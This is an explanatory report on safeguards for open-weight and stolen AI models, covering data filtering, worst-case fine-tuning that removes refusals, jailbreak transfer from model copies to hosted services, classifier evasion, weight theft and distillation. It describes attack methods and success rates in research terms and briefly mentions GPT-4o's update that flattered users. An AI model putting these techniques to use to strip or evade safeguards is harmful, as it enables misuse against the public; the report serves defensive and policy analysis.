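### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid removing knowledge from a model by never letting the model learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

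The filter worked in two stages so that it could handle hundreds of millions of documents cheaply:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". It approved any document that contained fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the collection.
2. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

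The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models were much harder to retrain than any model that had learned the material and then been through unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

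The difference makes sense because an attacker who retrains a model after unlearning is uncovering knowledge that is still there, while one who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject. That requires good teaching material and enough training for the model to learn it.

A quicker way to supply the knowledge is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it had never learned.

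Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using such summaries, so the two safeguards complemented each other. But fine-tuning the model and then giving it the summaries defeated every combination the researchers tried.

How much this gap matters depends on what is public. If a single paper contains everything the attacker needs, the attacker can read it and the model adds little. A model is more dangerous if it can find and combine scattered papers that the attacker couldn't understand alone. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, so one without knowledge of biology might miss relevant papers. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

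The developer of a hosted model could use the gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. This would also limit the damage from theft, because someone who stole only the weights would have a model without the dangerous knowledge.

The experiment has important limits. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard biosecurity questions. Guessing can also raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the standard questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also caution that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

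Also training the model on falsehoods did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with incorrect facts and added the results to the training data. Models trained on these rewritten documents often scored higher on the biosecurity questions than models trained on nothing about the subject. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

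### Where filtering does less

Filtering seems to work best on specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably prevent general behaviour, such as writing abusive text or trying to help with a harmful request, because a model can learn it from almost any training data.

Hacking is a difficult intermediate case because the skills needed to attack a program overlap heavily with those needed to write, test and defend one. Casper and colleagues list filtering out such intertwined abilities as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering them out can conflict with a developer's commercial interests, since customers value strong coding ability.

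Partly filtering the training data may not work even in biology. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Its training data still included a lot of biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document.

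### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI did not expect gpt-oss's safeguards to hold, so before releasing the weights in 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Developers had usually reported how often a new open-weight model refused unsafe requests, but that describes only the version they release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could do extensive further training but not build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker using OpenAI's training methods, which are among the best in the world.

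The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialised questions and correct faulty laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

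The resulting model was less capable overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold. A model crosses that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

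OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with open-weight models that attackers could already download. It was generally the best at biology, but only by small margins on most tests. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, when both used a web browser. OpenAI had not given the competing models the same harmful training, so the real difference was probably smaller. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

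This kind of testing helps a developer decide whether to release a model whose safeguards will fail, which is a more realistic question than whether the model refuses. It doesn't make a copy safer. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

The result estimates the worst case in 2025, but the copies will last much longer. Attackers may later find better training methods, collect better data or connect the model to tools that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. Wallace and colleagues found that training with a browser was a promising way to make the model more capable in biology, which shows how much the result can depend on the tools available. Their attacker also had a fixed budget, and the tests used stand-ins for real attacks. The researchers left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve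 AI systems, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area.

Comparing new models with existing open ones can also mislead over time. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may look acceptable, but the total increase may still be large. An absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, helps if the developer sets it low enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't add controls after the release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

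### How to measure durability

Safe makers have long had to describe protection that a determined attacker can eventually defeat. As Qi and colleagues note, a safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating applies only to that kind of attacker, those tools and that length of time.

Studies of AI safeguards usually report how many steps of fine-tuning a model withstood, which is a poor substitute for such a rating. Casper and colleagues found that developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while other researchers typically break the safeguards within several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run 10,000.

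The attacker's total cost is more informative. It has three main parts:

cost of an attack = data + computing power + skilled labour.

A safeguard lasts only if it withstands the easiest attacks, so two simple attacks that need no retraining matter a lot for SEAM, even if it is hard to fine-tune.

Deep Ignorance shows how different the three costs can be. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $70 at roughly $2 per processor-hour, the price implied by Vonk's estimate for GLM-5.3. Training a model 100 times larger on the same text might cost about 100 times as much, or $7,000, which an organised group could easily afford.

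Data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from the creators of WMDP, who spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. They think an attacker without such a collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, and a group with suitable experts may have less use for the model. If a few public papers in the prompt are enough, data would cost almost nothing.

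Skill is the hardest of the three to quantify. Tse and colleagues argue that only well-resourced attackers can run and retrain the largest open-weight models. But one person can share an altered copy with everyone else, so high resource requirements protect best against attackers who want to keep their version secret.

A good measure also has to count what the safeguard does to the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 open-weight models on harmful material for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they calculated

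score = safety × capability,

where safety is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then combined the scores from the whole attack. A model that holds out for 400 steps therefore does better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Multiplying the two also prevents a developer from getting a high score by ruining the model.

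TAR came last. Its strongest point by far was its average safety of 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The TAR model got about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, whereas random guessing would get about 25%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to almost anything.

Dahlgren and Muhamed count this as a failure because they want people to be able to adapt an open model without breaking it. A developer concerned only with attackers might disagree, because an attacker gains nothing if harmful retraining wrecks the model. SEAM is meant to produce that outcome. The combined score doesn't distinguish between a model that was poor from the start and one that broke only under attack.

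Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against tampering, scored highest. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain this, which would fit the results on filtering. The best of the three Llama models with special protection scored 0.321, and a similar Llama model without it scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be chance.

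### What researchers have shown at full scale

Almost all the evidence for lasting safeguards comes from small models. The main TAR experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and Deep Ignorance used models with 6.9 billion. The largest model in the AntiDote tests had 27 billion, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. A larger model might need more thorough filtering, because it may learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses. It might also infer missing facts from related ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions.

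The results from the larger gpt-oss-120b are less encouraging. OpenAI's reduction in biology data had no clear effect on the model, and its refusals almost disappeared in the test of an attacker with a large budget.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining require a lot of both. So far, the method most likely to have done this is thoroughly filtering a narrow scientific subject out of the training data. It could make a copy less useful for building a biological weapon for some time, but only if the developer does it before training begins.

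## Does holding a copy help an attacker against the updated model?

An attacker who holds a copy may still want to misuse the hosted model, which may be more capable and doesn't require the attacker to rent computers. The attacker can look for jailbreaks on the copy in private, then try the successful ones on the patched model. A jailbreak "transfers" if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker found it on.

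### Why practise on a copy?

Unlike a user of the hosted model, someone with a copy can see the model's intermediate calculations, which may show that a failed attempt came close. A program can use this information to adjust the attempt and retry it on the copy thousands of times. The developer can detect only the few attempts that the attacker then makes on the hosted model.

Practice therefore makes account bans less effective. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt had about a 20% chance of succeeding before a ban. If practice raises the success rate to 20% per attempt, that chance rises to about 86%.

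Seeing inside the model doesn't always help, though. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, a search guided by the model's internal calculations succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with about 33% for a search that made random changes. For some attacks, the main benefit of a copy may be that the attacker can keep trying.

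### The first transferable attacks

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that attacks developed on small open-weight models could work against the leading services of the time. The researchers used a program to search for text, much of it gibberish, that made a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They developed several such texts on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and tested them on 388 new requests.

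The last column of the table counts a request as answered if any of the texts worked.

| Hosted model | Request alone | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did so badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made the two models alike. They also found that searching for too long could make the text transfer less well, because it became too specialised to the practice models.

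These services are now obsolete, and later models have generally been harder targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved search that also used a Vicuna model for practice. The resulting text worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini.

### Practising on an unrelated open-weight model

Anyone can practise attacks on another developer's open-weight model without stealing anything. Whether those attacks also work on newer hosted models depends heavily on their type.

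Attacks that add gibberish to a prompt now seem to transfer poorly to other models. Hofer and colleagues built such attacks on Qwen3-4B, then took the ones that worked at least some of the time and tested them on other models. These succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reason may be that the added text carries less weight in another model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) gives an example in which the text's measured importance was 63% in the model used to build the attack and 35% in the target.

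Attacks in ordinary language can do much better. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) searched for invented conversations that would lead OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to answer harmful requests. The search used only the model's replies, not its internal calculations. They then sent 40 of the most successful conversations, unchanged, to five hosted models. These produced nearly complete harmful answers 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

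The high figures may overstate how much the jailbreaks added. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent gpt-oss-120b only the final request, without the invented conversation, it still gave a nearly complete harmful answer 48% of the time. The hosted models might also have answered some of the requests without a jailbreak. The figures also depend on what counts as success, since only 17.5% of the attacks on GPT-5 produced an answer with the highest harm score.

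GPT-5 did better in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), which reports that all the existing attacks tested on GPT-5 failed completely. A new attack succeeded 18.67% of the time, compared with 46.67% on the older GPT-4.1. The two studies used different attacks and requests, so they don't give a single transfer rate for GPT-5. Together they show that a model can resist many transferred attacks and still be vulnerable to a particular kind.

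Which model an attacker practices on also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack a range of models. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An open-weight model with strong safety training may therefore be more useful for practice than one that is easy to beat.

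An attacker who practises on an unrelated open-weight model has neither the hosted model's weights nor its filters. The developer can protect the service with better refusal training, new classifiers and changed system instructions, but the attacker can go back to the open-weight model to look for another jailbreak. By the earlier formula, if the developer takes two days to patch each jailbreak, an attacker who needs 10 days to find one has access one-sixth of the time. If practice reduces the search to two days, the attacker has access half the time.

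### Why similar models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to explain why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't. They compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by giving each the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly in its internal calculations. They called these prompts neighbours and calculated, for each pair of models,

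similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

The score is 1 if the models group the prompts identically and 0 if they have no links in common. The researchers then tried more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks never transferred poorly between highly similar models, although they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones.

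Attacks built on one model don't always transfer well to others from the same developer. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B worked about 57% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They worked only 36% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, less often than on a small Llama model from Meta. Hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most resistant, with Gemini models in between.

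An attacker can also make a practice model more like the target. Angell and colleagues trained three open-weight models, each on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. One model's similarity score with its target rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks then transferred better from all three models to their targets, even though the training included none of the targets' answers to harmful requests. This supports the suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT.

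It also creates a problem for developers, because a filter for harmful requests isn't designed to block harmless ones. However, the experiment targeted open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain against a leading hosted model.

### Practising on an older version

When the developer retrains the hosted model, a stolen copy becomes an older version of it. The two still have much in common, so jailbreaks developed on the copy may still work on the retrained model.

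In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case by fine-tuning eight open-weight models for ordinary tasks such as maths and programming. They assumed the attacker had the original model but could not query the fine-tuned version while preparing the attack. A standard gibberish attack built on the original succeeded against the fine-tuned version 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. It succeeded 30% to 70% of the time when built directly on the fine-tuned version.

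Full access to the original allowed a much better attack. Tan and colleagues made several fine-tuned versions themselves and looked for internal patterns in the original that predicted which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. An attack guided by these patterns succeeded 63% to 89% of the time against fine-tuned versions that they had not used to develop it.

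That fine-tuning was not meant to make the models safer. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a test by the security company Sophos that is closer to a safety update. Sophos collected 300 gibberish jailbreaks that always worked on a Llama 2 model, then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. Roughly 40% to 60% of the jailbreaks still worked. Changing the system instructions had a similarly limited effect. A developer who trained the model on the jailbreaks themselves would probably block more of them, but an attacker with a copy could look for others.

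Attackers can rely less on old weaknesses after several generations of models. Researchers got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by using languages rare in its training data. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found no such general weakness in newer models. GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa, and Gemini 3 Pro was about equally unsafe in both. One possible explanation is that developers used published attacks to train the newer models.

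Even between closely related models, whether an attack transfers can depend heavily on the surrounding software. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant malicious instructions in an AI agent's memory. The researchers developed the attacks on GPT-5-mini and tried them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 85% to 0% with one memory system, but only from 80% to 70% with another.

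New refusal training therefore gives uncertain protection against someone who has the previous weights. A new classifier doesn't have the same problem, because it can block an attack that still works on the main model. An attacker can't learn directly from the old copy what the new classifier blocks.

### Practising on a stolen copy of the current model

A stolen copy helps an attacker most while the service still runs the same weights. A jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals on the attacker's computer should also get past them on the service, apart from random variation between answers. New refusal training can change this, because the service would then run a newer version than the attacker's copy. Until then, the developer has to rely on safeguards that the attacker doesn't have.

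In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers protect a model from an attacker who has no copy of them. They placed one classifier before an open-weight model to check requests and another after it to check answers. An ordinary jailbreak method succeeded 0% of the time on a set of especially harmful requests.

The researchers then designed attacks to get past the model and both classifiers. The attacks had a 71% success rate when the system revealed which part had blocked an attempt, and a 33% success rate when the researchers instead practised on substitute classifiers. The second case is closer to that of a thief who has the main model but not its classifiers, and it shows that lacking them makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

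Practising on substitutes also took only 15 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 507. But McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising texts by checking them against the real classifiers separately, which a thief might not be able to do. The attack also would not have worked against classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

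They recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which safeguard caused a given refusal. Developers should also keep their classifiers private and make them different from public models, for example by training them on private data. A thief who takes the classifiers along with the main model can practise against both, but doesn't automatically get classifiers that the developer trains after the theft.

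A stolen copy helps more against some filters than others. If a classifier reads the main model's internal calculations, the thief can reproduce those calculations. The thief would still lack the classifier's own weights, but might find it easier to build a good substitute. A completely separate classifier is probably safer in this respect. Angell and colleagues also favour external classifiers.

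### Can attackers learn from comparing two versions?

Comparing ordinary software before and after a patch can help attackers find the flaw that was fixed. Comparing AI models is harder because retraining may slightly change billions of weights that have no obvious individual meaning, and users of a hosted model don't receive the new weights. No published study appears to have compared models before and after a safety update to find jailbreaks.

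The closest evidence comes from research on unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of some training text from a model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has both the old and new versions of the model. If the old version gives a word a much higher probability than the new one does, the word is more likely to come from the removed text. By comparing the versions, the attacker can therefore recover text that the old model would not have produced on its own.

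The researchers fine-tuned two small models on documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without a tenth of the data. They gave the attacker the first half of each removed passage and measured how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly.

| Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Comparison of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (Microsoft) | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

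An update meant to remove information can thus help an attacker recover it. But the result doesn't show that comparing refusals would reveal a jailbreak. The attack requires the probabilities that both models give to possible next words, which a hosted service may not provide.

Attackers can still compare their copy's ordinary answers with the updated model's. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and reports several undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. These were changes in style, but the same approach might show which requests a new version had started to refuse.

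This information would be most useful against services that still run the old version. Against the updated service, it might help an attacker decide where to look for variants that the patch missed. An attacker with a copy could do some of this work with the old model, but would have to query the new one to find out what changed.

### Making each deployment different

Many companies build services on the same few models, so a single jailbreak may work on all of them. Password systems have a similar problem. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and an attacker could prepare one list of common passwords with their scrambled versions and use it against many sites. Sites prevent this by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it.

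Vörös describes a way to "salt" a language model. It uses the finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal calculations. The developer fine-tunes the model to keep refusing harmful requests but to do so in a different way. The training minimises

ordinary training error + penalty for using the old refusal direction on harmful requests.

A jailbreak built to suppress the old direction should then stop working. Of the attacks that had always worked on the original models, 2.75% worked on the salted Llama 2 model and 1.35% on a salted Vicuna model. The salted models' scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

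*Snare* (2026) reports a similar result for another defence that fine-tunes a model to behave differently under attack. Gibberish attacks almost never transferred between the original and protected versions in either direction. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model's internal patterns less like those of other models.

The salting test covered only two old models, each with 7 billion parameters, and one kind of gibberish attack, which the researchers had prepared before salting the models. Vörös leaves larger models and other kinds of jailbreak to future work. Those other jailbreaks include attacks in ordinary language, which have recently transferred better to some hosted models than gibberish attacks have.

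Salting also doesn't protect a model if its salted weights are stolen, because the thief then has the salt. The developer could salt the hosted model again, but the thief could make many differently salted versions of the stolen copy and search for jailbreaks that work on all of them. Tan and colleagues used a similar approach successfully against ordinary fine-tuning. Until someone tries it against salting, the low success rates show only that salting can stop old jailbreaks, not that it can stop an attacker who knows about it.

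## Can a stolen or released model be called back?

Patching a hosted model does not change copies held elsewhere, so the remaining option is to take those copies away. Developers and governments can try to do this in several ways, but most depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the copy.

### Where the comparison with an intruder breaks down

A developer can't unplug the machine running a stolen or released model, because whoever holds the copy owns or rents that machine. An intruder in a network, by contrast, is using somebody else's equipment. FIRESTARTER survived Cisco's patches, but the agency could still unplug its own firewall.

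| | Intruder in a network | Holder of a copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the machine | The defender can search, wipe or disconnect it | The developer has no access to it |
| Connection | The intruder needs one to send commands and take out data | The holder needs none once the file has arrived |
| Traces | Logins, traffic and altered files may reveal the intruder | The developer sees nothing unless the holder reveals something |
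| Spares | The intruder has to plant each new foothold on another of the defender's machines | The holder can duplicate the file, and every duplicate works equally well |
| Complete removal | The defender has to clean or replace a limited number of machines | Somebody has to find every duplicate, wherever it is |

An intruder's traffic often reveals the intrusion, and a defender can cut the intruder off by disconnecting the device, even before finding the implant. Someone who copies a model needs a connection only until the copy is complete, and can then run the model on a machine that never goes online.

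Duplication makes the problem worse. Suppose that somebody trying to recall a model can find and delete each copy with probability q, and that finding one copy doesn't help with the others. If there are n copies, the chance of deleting all of them is

qⁿ.

If each copy has an independent 90% chance of being deleted, the chance of deleting all of them is about 35% for 10 copies and 0.003% for 100. Anyone with a surviving copy can make more. A network defender who has to find several footholds faces similar odds, but can rebuild the whole network as a last resort, which also removes most footholds nobody has found.

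Stolen weights are more like stolen data than an intruder's foothold in a network. Evicting the intruder ends the foothold but doesn't recover documents already copied. Owners can make some stolen data useless, such as a password, which they can change because it works only while their system accepts it. Developers can't disable stolen weights this way, because the weights don't need the developer's permission to run.

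### What a developer can still take back

OpenAI released both hosted and open-weight models in 2025. GPT-4o was hosted, so when its April update flattered users excessively, the company restored the previous version within days, and even users who preferred the update could not keep it.

In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues contrast the two releases and describe this one as irreversible. If testers had found the GPT-4o fault in gpt-oss a week after its release, OpenAI could have deleted the file from its own page but not from other people's computers. Deletion would still have had some value, because withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues note.

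Unauthorised use of a hosted model can look like theft of the weights, but is much easier to stop. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online chat group had reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

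Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what is probably the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the company's account. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any weights.

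Anthropic's response ended the contractors' use of the model, but it was fast only once the company knew about that use. The company also could not take back any answers the contractors had saved. If they had copied the weights, the same 90-minute response would have closed their access route but left them with a working model.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could reach Mythos, China had already done so. Lindner was guessing, but even if he was right, Anthropic could still have cut off any access through its own service.

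### How theft differs from open release

Theft and open release both put a model beyond the developer's control, but an open release gives it to anyone who wants it, including people who defend computer systems. Tse and colleagues list defenders' access among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own equipment when they respond to an attack. A theft gives the model to one attacker, who has reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would give rivals the same abilities and alert the developer.

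A developer that releases a model openly knows which version is in circulation and since when, but a developer whose model is stolen may not know about the theft. In that case it can't warn likely victims, and it has no special reason to change the hosted model before the thief starts practising attacks on the copy.

The cost of running a model limits individuals more than governments. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that a thief with the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief running a large model on a few rented machines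 would probably pay more per token, but still far less than the cost of training a comparable model.

A secret copy can also become public. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It says a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024, was arguably a second case.

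Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw one that is already open. RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. Guarding copies is still worthwhile after a secret theft, because the next thief might publish the weights.

### How well the leading companies guard their weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of outside hackers stealing a leading closed model's weights, as was true when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The Mythos incident involved only access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, mentions an earlier break-in that was also more limited than weight theft, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring,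 because a skilled thief would try to leave no evidence and a victim might not announce what it found.

RAND's report offers a way to judge how likely such a theft is. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and on records of real attacks to define five security levels, each named for the strongest attackers that a company at that level could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
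3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a dishonest employee.
4. The standard operations of leading state hacking organisations.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that even level 3 was well below what they would need against a state such as China.

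Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but it doesn't affect the main point, which Anthropic had already accepted. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading AI developer met that standard.

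Anthropic's risk report lists ten protections, including approval by two people before anyone can use the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The speed limit takes advantage of the size of leading models, which RAND estimated at terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits). The time needed to copy a model out is

size of the weights / speed of the transfer.

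Copying out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second and about 93 days at 1 million. The slower speed gives the defender much longer to notice, but that might still not be enough against a patient intruder. At that speed, an intruder who stayed for 393 days, the average in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases, could take more than 4 terabytes. These speeds are only illustrations, and a company that watches its weights closely should notice an intruder sooner than many of those victims did.

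According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. A company also can't isolate a model completely while selling access to it over the internet. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more anyway.

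Anthropic expects the problem to grow. It is adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies, and it thinks models are improving faster than the defences around them. Stealing the weights may also become relatively more attractive as the company tries to stop misuse of the hosted model by checking customers more carefully and making the model's answers harder to learn from.

### Distillation makes a partial copy

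People can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The new model learns only what those answers contain, so it may be much weaker than the original at anything they don't cover.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Since at least late 2024, these companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI,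 and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies also recognised distillation as a legitimate research technique. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

Anthropic had published more detailed figures in February. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China* reports that the company attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, along with commercial services that hid users' locations.

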